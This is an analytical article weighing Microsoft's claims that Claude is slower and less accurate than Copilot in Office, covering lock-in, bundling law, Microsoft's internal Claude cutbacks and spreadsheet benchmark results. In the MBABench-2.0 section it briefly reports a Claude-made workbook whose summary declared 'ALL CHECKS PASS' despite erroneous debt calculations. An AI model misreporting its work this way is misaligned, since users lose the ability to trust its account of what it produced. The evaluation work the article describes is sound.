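Two of Microsoft's claims about Gemini Enterprise need qualifying. Microsoft says the connectors create a mirror of the customer's Microsoft 365 data outside Microsoft's systems, but elsewhere on the same page it says Google either ingests the data or federates it. Federating normally means querying data where it already is, so the connectors probably create a mirror only when they are set up to ingest data. Microsoft also says Google offers only Gemini models. That may be true of Google's office assistants, but Google's cloud business sells Claude through Vertex AI, the platform Microsoft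 says customers typically need for advanced agents.

### Three reasons to avoid a single system

Customers often get new features first from the company that developed them. Anthropic previewed Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026, and Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which Kahn describes as built on top of Claude Cowork, on 9 March. That two-month gap is slightly overstated, because the preview was at first only for individual subscribers with Macs. But Anthropic had added controls for business administrators by 24 February. Similarly, Anthropic's add-in for Word was generally available in early May, while Microsoft planned to let Copilot use Claude in Word that summer.

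The same could apply to models. Anthropic released twelve for general use between early February and early November, including new versions of Opus in February, April, May, July and September. If Copilot took two months to add each Opus, its users would usually be a version behind. They might not notice the difference in a meeting summary, but a team building complicated financial models might. The argument is less clear-cut for OpenAI because Azure gets OpenAI's new products before other clouds do, though Microsoft does not have to add them to Copilot.

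Getting new models first also has risks. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after releasing it, and restored it on 1 July. Anyone who had reorganised their work around it had to use something else for almost three weeks.

A separate supplier can also have more reason to work well with everyone's software. In January 2026 Anthropic let users work in tools such as Asana, Slack and Figma inside Claude, according to its *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026). A Salesforce plugin with 37 prepared sales skills followed in September. In November, Anthropic let partners embed their apps in Claude, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Expands Claude AI With Spreadsheets, Data Dashboards* (2026) lists Adobe, Salesforce and Atlassian among the integrations. Copilot has connectors too, so this is a difference of degree. An app may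 also not offer all its functions inside Claude, because each connector's developer decides what users can see and do there, according to Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude*.

The last reason is to avoid lock-in, where a supplier becomes too hard to leave. A company that adopts Copilot might build agents in Copilot Studio, manage them through Agent 365 and train its staff to rely on Work IQ. If it cancelled Copilot, it would keep its documents but lose much of this other work. If it later left Microsoft 365 altogether, it would have to replace its AI assistant as well as its email and office software. A supplier that knows this can raise prices or improve its product more slowly.

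Anthropic has made its own products easier to leave in some ways. Its connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI products to other software, so a company that builds a connector can reuse it with any other AI product that supports the standard. Claude Sheets exports to Excel's format. But Anthropic also wants teams to keep their spreadsheets, whiteboards and meeting notes in Claude, and the more they keep there, the harder it will be to move. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic to escape lock-in could end up locked in to Claude instead.

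### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft's best answer is that Copilot offers a choice of models. Parekh notes that Charles Lamanna calls it "the Costco of AI", after the American retailer that sells its own brand alongside others. If a Claude model suddenly becomes unavailable, a Copilot customer can switch to GPT under the same contract and controls, while a customer who buys only from Anthropic can switch only to another Claude model.

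Microsoft's customers can choose only from the models Microsoft decides to offer. Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*, noted in June that Claude was not available in every Copilot feature and did not replace OpenAI's models as the default. For most Office users, Microsoft's router chooses the model. A company that wants a particular model for a particular job has more control if it buys that model directly from its developer.

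Copilot reduces a company's dependence on a model maker but increases its dependence on Microsoft. Buying from Anthropic or OpenAI does roughly the opposite. For many companies, dependence on Microsoft is the more serious problem, because switching models can be as easy as choosing another from a menu, while moving years of files, permissions and agents is a large project. But most of that dependence comes from Microsoft 365, which these companies were using long before Copilot. Refusing Copilot would stop the dependence from growing but wouldn't reduce it much.

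Having one contract and one set of controls is an advantage, but other companies can offer a version of it. Axios says Amazon's Bedrock gives customers access to all the major models. On 2 December, Anthropic announced a preview of its managed agents on Bedrock, under the Amazon controls that customers already use. That may be simpler for a company whose systems run on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft has the stronger claim where the work is mainly Office documents, email and Teams meetings.

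### Bundles and competition law

Microsoft can also make its reply more persuasive by selling Copilot in a bundle. E7, which it launched in March, combines its business software with its AI products. For a company that has already paid for Copilot this way, the whole price of Claude or ChatGPT is an extra cost, so the rival has to be enough better than Copilot to justify paying for both.

Bundling may well save money for customers who would have bought everything in the bundle anyway, but competition authorities worry about cases where it keeps out a better product. The European Commission investigated Microsoft over Teams after a complaint from Slack, a rival messaging service, and in September 2025 accepted Microsoft's commitments to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price. Those commitments do not cover Copilot, but rivals could make a similar complaint about an AI assistant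 that comes with Office.

### Which customers should buy directly

Microsoft's argument is strongest for a company with thousands of employees who use Office and Teams all day and mostly want help with emails, meetings and routine documents. Finding the right file would help them far more than having the newest model. A small IT department would also have good reason to avoid configuring a second product.

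Buying directly makes more sense for a company that works mostly outside Microsoft 365, or for a software or research firm that needs new capabilities as soon as they come out and has the staff to manage several suppliers.

Many companies could reasonably buy both Copilot and a rival product. A bank, for example, might give most of its staff Copilot and buy Claude for the hundred analysts who build its financial models. It would have to secure and pay for two products, but it would need to justify Claude only for those analysts.

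## The objection that Microsoft is criticising its own suppliers

Microsoft was coaching its staff to tell customers that Claude is weak while selling them Copilot, which uses Claude as one of its models. The Next Web considers this the most striking thing about the July sessions, though it sees nothing improper in coaching salespeople to criticise a competitor.

The objection is stronger because Microsoft has a motive to criticise Claude. Microsoft pays Anthropic for its models, and Microsoft's AI chief has said he wants to stop. Customers who already think little of Claude are unlikely to complain when Microsoft replaces it. The salespeople criticising Claude also have quotas to meet, and The Next Web argues that a slide from them is poor evidence compared with the benchmarks buyers consulted when they chose Claude.

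A sceptic could add that Microsoft began paying for Claude because it did better at some Office tasks. A company's purchases are usually better evidence of its opinion than what it tells its sales staff.

Customers need evidence from someone other than Microsoft because it has an interest in criticising its rivals, but that interest doesn't make the criticism wrong. The charge of contradiction could be more serious, because if it is right, Microsoft's sales pitch undermines its own product.

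### What Andreou could have meant by "Claude"

If Jacob Andreou meant Claude the model, his criticism would also apply to Copilot whenever Copilot runs on Claude. A customer who believed him would have good reason to turn Claude off in Copilot, and to ask why Microsoft had turned it on by default for most commercial customers.

Microsoft could partly answer this objection. Berry notes that OpenAI's models remain the default in Copilot, so Copilot may have been running on GPT in Andreou's demonstration. If so, Andreou could say without contradicting himself that GPT had beaten Claude on those tasks, and Microsoft could still sell Claude for the tasks it does better. But the credit would go to OpenAI, which the sales staff were also supposed to criticise.

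Suppose he meant Anthropic's product, such as Claude for Excel. An analyst asks both Copilot and the add-in why travel costs rose last quarter, and both send the question to the same version of Claude. Copilot finds the latest expenses workbook and includes it. The add-in, with no connector set up, has only the open workbook, which is a quarter out of date. Copilot answers correctly and the add-in doesn't, even though the model reasoned equally well both times. The products can also differ in speed, since some of the time goes on finding files and writing changes to them. Criticising the add-in for being wrong or slow would therefore not be a criticism of Copilot.

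Andreou's third criticism, that Claude lacked security integrations, applies only to the product. Permissions, sensitivity labels and audit records belong to the software around a model, whether the model runs in Copilot or in Anthropic's add-in. It is simpler to assume that he was talking about the product throughout than that he changed subject between criticisms.

The press accounts differ on whether Andreou criticised rival products or the models behind them, and none can settle what he said. Bloomberg's opening line, which AInauten reproduces, refers to shortcomings in "products", and CXM describes a comparison with Copilot's performance inside the Office apps. PYMNTS first refers to rival products but then says that Andreou criticised "the rival model". The Next Web's charge of contradiction depends on taking him to mean the model. TechRadar says only "Claude". CXM puts Andreou's criticisms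 in quotation marks, but The Next Web paraphrases him in almost the same words, so the quotations are probably a journalist's summary.

The contradiction therefore mostly disappears, but it could easily come back in a sales meeting. A salesperson might shorten "Anthropic's Excel add-in didn't find the file" to "Claude is less accurate", which criticises part of what Copilot customers pay for.

The Next Web's theory about the motive has a similar problem. If Microsoft wanted customers to think badly of the Claude models so that it could quietly drop them, it would also damage the Copilot features that depend on those models, most prominently Copilot Cowork.

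### Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork

Anthropic's launch of Claude Cowork in January 2026 helped set off a fall of nearly $1 trillion in the value of software companies, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches AI tool that competes with Anthropic* (2026). Microsoft lost about $220 billion of that in one week. In March it responded with Copilot Cowork.

Microsoft was open about using Anthropic's technology, writing that it was bringing "the technology platform that powers Claude Cowork" into Copilot. Briefly's *Microsoft debuts Copilot Cowork built on Anthropic's tech and E7 product suite* summarises a Fortune interview in which Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing executive, said that Copilot Cowork used Claude for its reasoning and the same agentic harness as Claude Cowork. A harness is the software that lets a model use other programs and limits what it can do with them.

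In videos dated 28 and 29 April on its Claude page, Microsoft faults Claude Cowork for not completing actions in Outlook and Teams. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* that Copilot Cowork ran only on Anthropic's models until 16 June. Both products in Microsoft's demonstration were therefore using Claude, possibly in different versions.

This makes it the clearest example of how both of Microsoft's positions can be true. Suppose a manager asks Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork to move a meeting and send everyone a new agenda. Claude can work out the same steps in both products: find the meeting, check people's calendars, choose a time, write the agenda and send it. Copilot Cowork can then make the changes in Outlook. In April, Anthropic's connector could read the calendar but not change it, so Claude Cowork could have planned the task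 correctly and still failed to finish it. Claude Cowork could also automate tasks in a web browser, according to VentureBeat, so it might have been able to make the changes in Outlook on the web. Microsoft does not say whether anyone tried that.

A different task could easily reverse the result. VentureBeat notes that Claude Cowork could connect to Google Drive, Slack, DocuSign and Salesforce. If the manager needed a contract from Google Drive signed in DocuSign and recorded in Salesforce, Anthropic's product might well do better, with both products again using much the same model.

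A customer can find Claude listed in both Microsoft's and Anthropic's products and still get a weaker version in one of them. When Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people adopt AI, asked whether it would use "lower-end models or older models without telling you the way Copilot does", GeekWire reported. He also wondered whether Microsoft would keep the product up to date, since Anthropic was improving its own version quickly.

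The example has also become less clear-cut since Microsoft released Copilot Cowork generally on 16 June and began offering other models in it. In early October, Microsoft's comparison page still described the product as limited to its Frontier testing program. The same page criticises Claude while recommending Copilot for offering "the latest AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic".

### Microsoft's own use of Claude

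Microsoft was also one of Anthropic's biggest customers for Claude Code, a tool for programmers. In December 2025 it told thousands of engineers, product managers and designers that they could use Claude Code at the company's expense, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI*. Staff used it on products including Windows and Microsoft 365. Officially, they were comparing it with Microsoft's own tools, but Heise's *Microsoft's unusual test* said the scale suggested that those tools might not fully meet Microsoft's needs.

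In May 2026, Microsoft was reportedly cancelling most of the direct Claude Code licences in Experiences and Devices, the division that makes Windows, Microsoft 365 and Teams. Engineers had until 30 June, the end of the financial year, to move to the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, where they could still choose Claude models. Microsoft was replacing Anthropic's product while keeping Anthropic's models, much as it does when it sells Copilot.

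The next restriction did concern a model, Claude Fable 5. On 10 June, a day after Anthropic released it, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft was keeping it from its own staff. Anthropic had introduced new data retention rules for Fable 5, while Microsoft's staff used the other Claude models under terms that barred Anthropic from keeping any data. Microsoft worried that sensitive information could be exposed in Anthropic's systems, as Okemwa explained in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (2026).

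Microsoft had already made Fable 5 available to customers of GitHub Copilot and Foundry, its service for building AI applications. So for a short time it was selling a model that it would not let its own engineers use. This inconsistency is more awkward than the one between Copilot and the July pitch. Microsoft could reply that its customers were free to judge the risk for themselves, and that few of them have anything as sensitive as the Windows source code.

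404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reported that in August Microsoft limited how much engineers could spend on AI tools of any kind. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as much AI as possible. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure and charge for use. Jay Parikh, one of the speakers at the July sessions, wrote the memo about the limit. He wrote that Microsoft was still "AI-first", according to ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’*. Microsoft declined to comment.

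The Information's October report, *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*, and accounts based on it say that executives had expected Microsoft to spend at least $1 billion a year on its own use of Anthropic's technology, but had since cut that figure by a third or more. Sina Finance's *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026) adds that Parikh and Scott Guthrie, who runs the Azure business, told managers to watch their employees' AI consumption and to favour models from companies other than Anthropic. Executives can now see how much AI each employee uses every day and which models they choose in GitHub Copilot.

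Microsoft also lowered the monthly spending limit in its cloud and AI division from $100,000 per person to about $10,000 in most cases. The cut is less drastic than it sounds, because the old limit can't have been a serious budget. The division has more than 60,000 employees, and if all of them had reached it, Microsoft would have spent $6 billion a month. The new limit is still more than most engineers are likely to need, since Microsoft's internal guidance said many of them spent between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a month. Some still complained that they could no longer use models freely.

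### Cost or quality

Microsoft said it made the May cancellations because it wanted engineers to share one tool that it could improve directly with GitHub. The Next Web accepts this but points out that it had been equally true six months earlier, and argues that the difference was the bill. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) also treats the cancellations as a sign that heavy use of AI was becoming too expensive.

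Other companies had the same problem. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI coding budget in four months, as the share of its roughly 5,000 engineers using Claude Code rose from 32% to 84%. Meta cut the number of employees using Claude Code from about 60,000 to 30,000, mostly by nudging them towards its own tools, Kanchwala reported in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*. Microsoft's August limits applied to every supplier's models, which also suggests money was the main concern.

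The evidence that Microsoft cut back because Claude was poor is much weaker. By several accounts Claude Code had become the preferred tool in Experiences and Devices, and engineers who disliked it would have stopped using it without a spending limit. In October a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was directing staff to GitHub Copilot but that engineers could still pick other models. It would be strange for Microsoft to allow this if the models were bad.

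Quality could still matter indirectly. If Microsoft's cheaper models became good enough for routine programming, paying more for Claude would make less sense, even if Claude remained better.

None of this is strong evidence for or against Andreou's comparison, because writing software is a different job from editing a spreadsheet in Excel. Microsoft's engineers could have been right to like Claude Code even if Andreou was right that Claude for Excel was worse than Copilot. The cutbacks don't support his criticism either, since Microsoft had reasons for them unrelated to how well Claude works.

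### How buyers respond to criticism of a competitor

Research on advertising suggests that criticising a competitor can work, but that it makes people trust the seller somewhat less. In *Comparative Versus Noncomparative Advertising* (1997), Dhruv Grewal and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies. Advertisements that compared a product with a competitor's got more attention than other advertisements and made people more likely to buy, but people found the source less believable and liked the advertisement less.

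In *Push-Me Pull-You* (2016), Simon Anderson and colleagues recorded which brands attacked which in US television advertisements for non-prescription painkillers from 2001 to 2005, then used real sales and a model of the market to estimate the effects. An attack on a competitor improved the advertiser's own reputation for quality only half as much as an advertisement that praised its product. It harmed the target more than it helped the advertiser, and brands that were neither attacker nor target also benefited. If the same is true of AI assistants, a Microsoft salesperson who puts a customer off Claude may be helping OpenAI or Google.

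Criticism can also make the speaker look worse. *Spontaneous Trait Transference*, a 1998 paper by John Skowronski and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people associated speakers with the traits those speakers described in somebody else. Someone who talked about another person's cruelty, for instance, seemed a little crueller. The experiments concerned people's characters, so they are only loosely relevant to a salesperson who calls a product inaccurate.

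All this research is about individuals making quick judgements. A company buying thousands of Copilot seats will usually run a trial and have its security staff review the product, so it should rely less on what the salesperson says. The company may also know that Copilot uses Claude, and think less of a salesperson who leaves that out.

### Legal limits on false comparisons

In the United States, the main federal law is section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, which lets a company sue a competitor that misrepresents either side's products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The company has to show that the claim was false or misleading, that it was likely to influence buyers, and that it caused harm. Courts generally ignore vague boasts such as "the best AI for work". Calling a product "slower" or "less accurate" is riskier because someone can test the claim.

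The July sessions were not themselves promotion, since the audience was Microsoft's own staff. What matters legally is what the staff then told customers, and US courts have reached different results on private sales talk:

- In *Fashion Boutique of Short Hills v. Fendi USA* (2002), a retailer complained that Fendi's shop staff had run down its goods to customers. It had evidence of 27 remarks in a market of thousands of customers. The appeals court decided that this was too little to count as advertising or promotion, which required an organised campaign to reach the market.
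- In *Seven-Up v. Coca-Cola* (1996), Coca-Cola had used a sales presentation to persuade independent bottlers to switch from 7UP to Sprite. Another appeals court decided that this did count, because there were so few potential buyers, although Seven-Up lost the case on other grounds.

The Lanham Act probably wouldn't cover a stray remark by one Copilot salesperson. It could well cover a slide shown to hundreds of corporate customers, and coaching from headquarters would help to show that the campaign was organised. State laws on business disparagement can cover even a single conversation, but they usually require the company suing to prove a specific financial loss and that the speaker knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true.

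The distinction between models and products could matter in such a case. A salesperson might say "Claude is less accurate" based on a test of the Excel add-in. If customers took this to be about the model, Anthropic could argue that the statement was misleading even though the test was done honestly.

European Union law is stricter in some respects. Directive 2006/114/EC allows a company to compare its product with a competitor's if the comparison is objective, not misleading and based on relevant features that can be verified. The company may not discredit or denigrate the competitor, and a court can require it to produce evidence for its factual claims. Andreou's comparison would be difficult to use under these rules while the test behind it remains unpublished, because customers could not check it.

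The directive defines advertising as a representation "in any form" that promotes goods or services, and sets no minimum audience, so in principle it covers a slide shown to a single buyer. But Anthropic would first have to find out what the salesperson had said, and customers have little reason to tell it.

In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, part of the US advertising industry's system of self-regulation, objected to some of Microsoft's claims about Copilot, though not to its comparisons with competitors. One claim was that 67% to 75% of users said Copilot made them more productive, depending on how long they had used it. The division found that the study behind this claim showed only that people felt more productive, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. It also asked Microsoft to be clearer about the limits of Business Chat, a Copilot feature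 that answers questions across a company's files. The division can't force a company to comply, but Microsoft said it would follow the recommendations.

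## Whether Claude is slower and less accurate in Office

Andreou's claim that Claude is slower and less accurate than Copilot in the Office apps should be easy to check, since anyone can buy both products and give them the same work. But the claim could refer to how long a product takes, whether the finished document is correct, or whether the product found the right company file. Copilot could be better at finding files and still make more mistakes with them.

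Two small public tests have compared Copilot and Claude in Excel. Claude's work got higher ratings in both, and speed results were mixed in the one that timed each product separately. The larger academic tests don't include Copilot, so there is no large independent comparison of the two in Excel to confirm or refute what Andreou told the sales staff.

### The demonstrations of 2025

In 2025, Charles Lamanna tried to persuade Satya Nadella to pay for Anthropic's models by showing him that they were better than OpenAI's at maths in Excel and at making good-looking PowerPoint slides, according to Parekh. Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly plans to start using Anthropic models*, which also draws on The Information's reporting, adds that Microsoft thought Claude Sonnet 4 was better than GPT-5 in "subtle but important ways", although Sonnet 4 was not Anthropic's most powerful model at the time.

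Microsoft could use OpenAI's models for free, so it had a good reason to prefer them to Claude. That makes the demonstrations in which Claude impressed it more credible than most. But the tasks are not public, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced those models several times since.

Tests of finished products from the same year gave conflicting results. In October, Shortcut (2025), which sells its own AI agent for Excel, published a ranking based on SpreadsheetBench, a set of small spreadsheet edits taken from questions on Excel forums. Copilot's Agent Mode, which works through a task in several steps, scored 57.2%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.9%. Nobody had verified either score, and the Claude entry was not the Excel add-in.

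Simon Thorne's 2025 study of AI on spreadsheet tasks had almost the opposite result. Copilot came second from last, ahead of only a small OpenAI model, according to *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets*, an article from the accountancy body ICAEW. Even the best models got only about two-thirds of the tasks right.

### How the models compared in 2026

Some researchers test models directly, outside Office. Their results show whether Claude is weak at this kind of work, but not how well Anthropic's add-in or Copilot uses it.

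*SpreadsheetBench 2*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Renmin University of China and elsewhere, tests AI models on 321 tasks based on real financial reports and company filings. The tasks include completing templates, building financial models, finding errors and making charts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.9%, GPT-5.2 26.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.7%.

Those scores are low partly because, except for the charts, a single wrong cell counted as failure. In the financial modelling tasks, Opus 4.6 got about 90% of the required cell changes right but completed only 34% of the workbooks without an error. Either number could reasonably appear on a sales slide as Claude's "accuracy".

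Parekh wrote in October that OpenAI's models had caught up with Anthropic's in recent months, and that Lamanna was having Copilot rely more on OpenAI's for longer tasks. Microsoft still runs OpenAI's models for free, so this isn't purely a judgement about quality.

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) gives a more detailed picture. Vals AI, a testing company, asks models to build the kind of workbook that junior bankers make, such as a company valuation, which would take an expert at least five hours. In one version of each task the model fills in a template, and its cells must match the correct answers exactly. In the other it starts from nothing and can earn partial credit. These are some of the results as of 20 October:

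| Model | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.7% | 38 min 36 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 15 min 11 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.7% | 29 min 32 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.9% | 35 min 6 s |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.2% | 38 min 26 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 9 min 50 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 13 min 24 s |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both in use in the spring, are practically level. Among the newer models, Claude is again ahead, leading GPT-6 Astra by about five percentage points.

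The times are the best public support for Andreou's claim that Claude is slower. Opus 4.7 took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5, and Fable 5.1 took more than twice as long as GPT-6 Astra. If Copilot was running on an OpenAI model in his demonstration, it could well have been faster than Claude for Excel. But Copilot would lose much of that advantage whenever it ran on Claude. The models worked through a command line, so these times leave out the time an add-in takes to read and edit an open workbook.

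The accuracy scores give Andreou less help. They show Claude as roughly equal to OpenAI's models or slightly better.

### Copilot and Claude side by side in Excel

Ankura, a consulting firm, gave identical prompts to Copilot's Agent Mode, Claude for Excel, ChatGPT's Excel add-in and two versions of Shortcut. Each product had to build a long-range plan, a 13-week cash flow forecast and an analysis of customer profitability for a fictional retailer with sales of about $180 million. Ankura's *Putting AI to the Test* (2026) reports that all produced a structurally complete model in 7 to 10 minutes, but none was ready to use. Each had faulty formulas or an incomplete or inconsistent structure. The testers sent one prompt per task and asked for no corrections, so follow-up prompts might have improved the results.

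Shortcut (2026) published Ankura's scores in May, because its paid version won with 3.3. Claude for Excel came second with 2.9, Copilot third with 2.5, and ChatGPT scored 1.9. Claude beat Copilot on all three tasks, by between 0.2 and 0.4 points. Shortcut does not give the scale, and it ranks its own free version above ChatGPT even though the free version scored lower, so its table contains a mistake. The safest reading is that Ankura thought Claude did somewhat better than Copilot and that neither did very well.

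Career Principles' *Testing 4 of the Best AI Tools in Excel*, an undated article by the finance instructor Kenji Farre, has separate times for each product. Farre gave Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT and a specialist tool called Tracelight the same five tasks and files:

| Task | Copilot | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Amazon's balance sheet from its annual report and calculate ratios | 1:18 | 2:45 | 0:47 |
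| Find the differences between two files | 1:34 | 2:28 | 1:03 |
| Build a 12-month forecast with three scenarios | 8:00 | 4:50 | 0:43 |
| Find errors in a financial model | Stopped after 10 minutes | 2:04 | 0:34 |
| Reorganise and analyse World Cup results | 12:33 | 9:23 | 2:08 |

Copilot was faster on the two shortest tasks and slower on the longer ones. On the four tasks that both completed, Claude took 19 minutes 26 seconds in total and Copilot took 23 minutes 25 seconds. Copilot's time for the balance sheet probably makes it look faster than it was, because its editing mode failed and Farre had to try again in chat mode, which created a new file.

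Farre preferred Claude's work to Copilot's on all five tasks. Claude found every error he had planted in the financial model, while Copilot never answered. But Claude entered the balance sheet's subtotals as fixed numbers, so they would not update if someone corrected a figure above them. On the World Cup task, it gave a full list of teams instead of the top ten. Claude and Copilot both left out the filter buttons he had asked for, and Copilot's analysis sheet showed an error.

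ChatGPT built the forecast in 43 seconds, but the calculations broke when Farre changed the scenario.

Tracelight sponsored the article and won the comparison, which is a good reason to distrust its first-place ranking. But it had no obvious interest in whether Claude beat Copilot.

Claude therefore did better than Copilot on all eight tasks in the two comparisons, the opposite of what Andreou told the sales staff about accuracy. The evidence is still weak, because the tasks were mostly financial and each product had only one real attempt at each. Neither article mentions blind scoring, in which the judge doesn't know which product made which file. Microsoft may also have improved Copilot between Ankura's test and the July sessions.

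Copilot could even have been running on Claude. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365): Agent Mode in Excel for desktop apps* (2025) lists a choice between OpenAI and Anthropic models for eligible users, and neither article names the model Copilot used. If it was Claude, the results would compare the two companies' software rather than their models.

### Whether Claude gets worse inside Excel

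Andreou was talking about Claude inside Microsoft's apps, so it also matters whether Anthropic's add-in performs worse than Claude does elsewhere. Several studies have looked at this, but none included Copilot.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* tested four spreadsheet products by hand on 30 of its tasks. Claude for Excel did best, ahead of ChatGPT for Excel and two Chinese products, but none of the four did better than the models had done in the researchers' own software. Some of the researchers work at Shortcut, a competitor, although they did not include Shortcut's own agent in the comparison.

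*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from financial modelling competitions and training courses. Finance experts who inspected the workbooks found that Claude and ChatGPT did worse in their Excel add-ins than Claude did on the web. The add-ins left out unit labels, used inconsistent colours and often entered fixed numbers instead of formulas. The numbers were usually right, but the results would not have updated if a manager had changed an assumption.

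In October, the same group published a second test, *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), and made all 101 tasks public. The longest would take an experienced modeller about 33 hours. The group ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's add-ins in the web version of Excel and compared them with the same companies' other products. A workbook passed only if every answer was correct and it broke few of the 129 rules for a clear, reusable spreadsheet.

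GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, was the best system, but it passed only 16% of the tasks. On answers alone, Claude Fable 5.1 was narrowly the most accurate model when it ran in Claude Code or Claude Cowork, and it was nearly as accurate in the Excel add-in. However, the add-in's workbooks were harder to check because they often lacked explanations and sources. One workbook, made with Claude Opus 5, had a summary that read "ALL CHECKS PASS" even though its debt calculations contained errors.

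OpenAI and Anthropic both supported this research, and each system had one recorded attempt per task. But the research covered 101 tasks, far more than either comparison with Copilot.

Another study, *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026), is more favourable to the add-in. In cases from MBA teaching, Claude did very well at building models and at testing how their results changed with different assumptions. In one case, though, it changed a figure in the data and so got the wrong results.

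A weaker version of Andreou's claim therefore has some truth, because Claude's work in Excel is less polished than its work elsewhere, even if its answers are about as accurate. But Ankura and Farre both thought that Copilot was not more polished than Claude.

### Word, PowerPoint and Outlook

Some of the best evidence about Word and PowerPoint comes from Microsoft itself. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, tested how well AI products understand Office files. They are a team of current and former Microsoft researchers, and they collected the answers between 2 April and 18 May, about two months before Andreou spoke. They gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini the files through their ordinary web chats and asked 902 questions about details such as tables, charts, comments and formulas. They also asked 120 harder questions that required professional knowledge.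 These are the percentages of points that each product got right:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details in Word files | 91.5% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| Details in PowerPoint files | 86.6% | 85.9% | 64.9% |
| Details in Excel files | 71.1% | 72.6% | 61.0% |
| Professional questions | 56.8% | 59.3% | 45.7% |

Claude was far ahead on Word files and about level with ChatGPT on the rest. The gap in Word may be due more to ChatGPT's software than to its model. ChatGPT got only 6% of the points on hyperlinks and 17% on page headers, which suggests that the model may never have received the links and headers.

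Shaik and colleagues give no score for Copilot, and they tested reading rather than writing or editing. Their results still make it hard to believe that Claude is generally bad with Office documents. If Claude for Word makes more mistakes than Copilot, the cause is more likely to be the add-in than the model.

Making and editing slides is a different skill. *PPTArena* (2025) tests edits to existing PowerPoint files. It compares products such as ChatGPT, Gemini's command-line tool and MiniMax Agent, but not Copilot or Claude.

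None of these tests covers Outlook. Good results on documents are weak evidence of how well a product works there, because one that writes well might still send an email to the wrong person or book a meeting at the wrong time.

### Finding the right document

Microsoft's case is strongest on finding relevant work files. Copilot can search an employee's work files for context while working in Excel, according to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* In Microsoft's own videos, Claude's Excel add-in did not find the document it needed. Microsoft says its comparison used Claude Enterprise with the Microsoft 365 connector, but does not say whether the add-in had access to the connector in that demonstration.

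The independent tests do not settle whether Claude is slower and less accurate in Office, because the testers supplied the material for each task. That is a sensible way to test analysis, but it leaves out finding the material, where Copilot should have the biggest advantage.

A product that opens an out-of-date contract can produce a well-written renewal letter with the wrong price. Claude could therefore do best on every test that supplies the files and still be less useful to someone who doesn't know which contract is current.

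### Why a few demonstrations are not enough

Suppose one product completes 80% of a company's tasks correctly and another completes 70%. That difference is big enough to matter to a buyer. But if someone tries five tasks on each, the better product will get more right only about half the time. The worse one will win about 23% of the time, and they will tie about 27% of the time.

Two error rates determine how many tasks are enough. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula. If each product gets its own separate set of tasks, the number needed for each is:

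(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The middle part of the formula measures how much luck affects the results. The last part is the square of the difference between the products, so detecting a smaller difference takes many more tasks. Telling 80% from 75% would take about 1,090 tasks per product.

A test usually needs fewer tasks if both products do the same ones, because a task that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't favour either. If the 80% and 70% products had different results on only one task in five, about 155 tasks would be enough.

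Testing more tasks also evens out the variation between attempts. Shaik and colleagues put 120 professional questions to each product three times, and the overall scores, each an average of more than 5,000 separate points, typically varied by half a percentage point or less. The quality of a single spreadsheet can vary far more from one attempt to the next, since one bad formula can spoil it.

None of this helps if the seller picks the tasks. Suppose two products each complete 80% of tasks, and their failures are independent. Out of 50 tasks, the seller's product will get about eight right that the rival's gets wrong. The seller could make a convincing set of videos from those eight without faking any, and viewers couldn't tell how the tasks had been chosen.

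Other sellers' comparisons also tend to favour the seller. GPT for Work's *AI Agents for Excel* compares the company's product with Copilot and Claude on eleven timed tasks, and that product gave the best results on ten.

### What a fair test would look like

People with no stake in the result should choose the tasks from ordinary work in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook before testing starts. Both products should use the same account, files and permissions, and Claude should have its Microsoft 365 connector switched on. The files should include old drafts and near-duplicates, as real company folders do.

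The testers should try three setups:

- Copilot with an OpenAI model selected
- Copilot with a Claude model selected
- Anthropic's add-in with the same Claude model, or the closest available version

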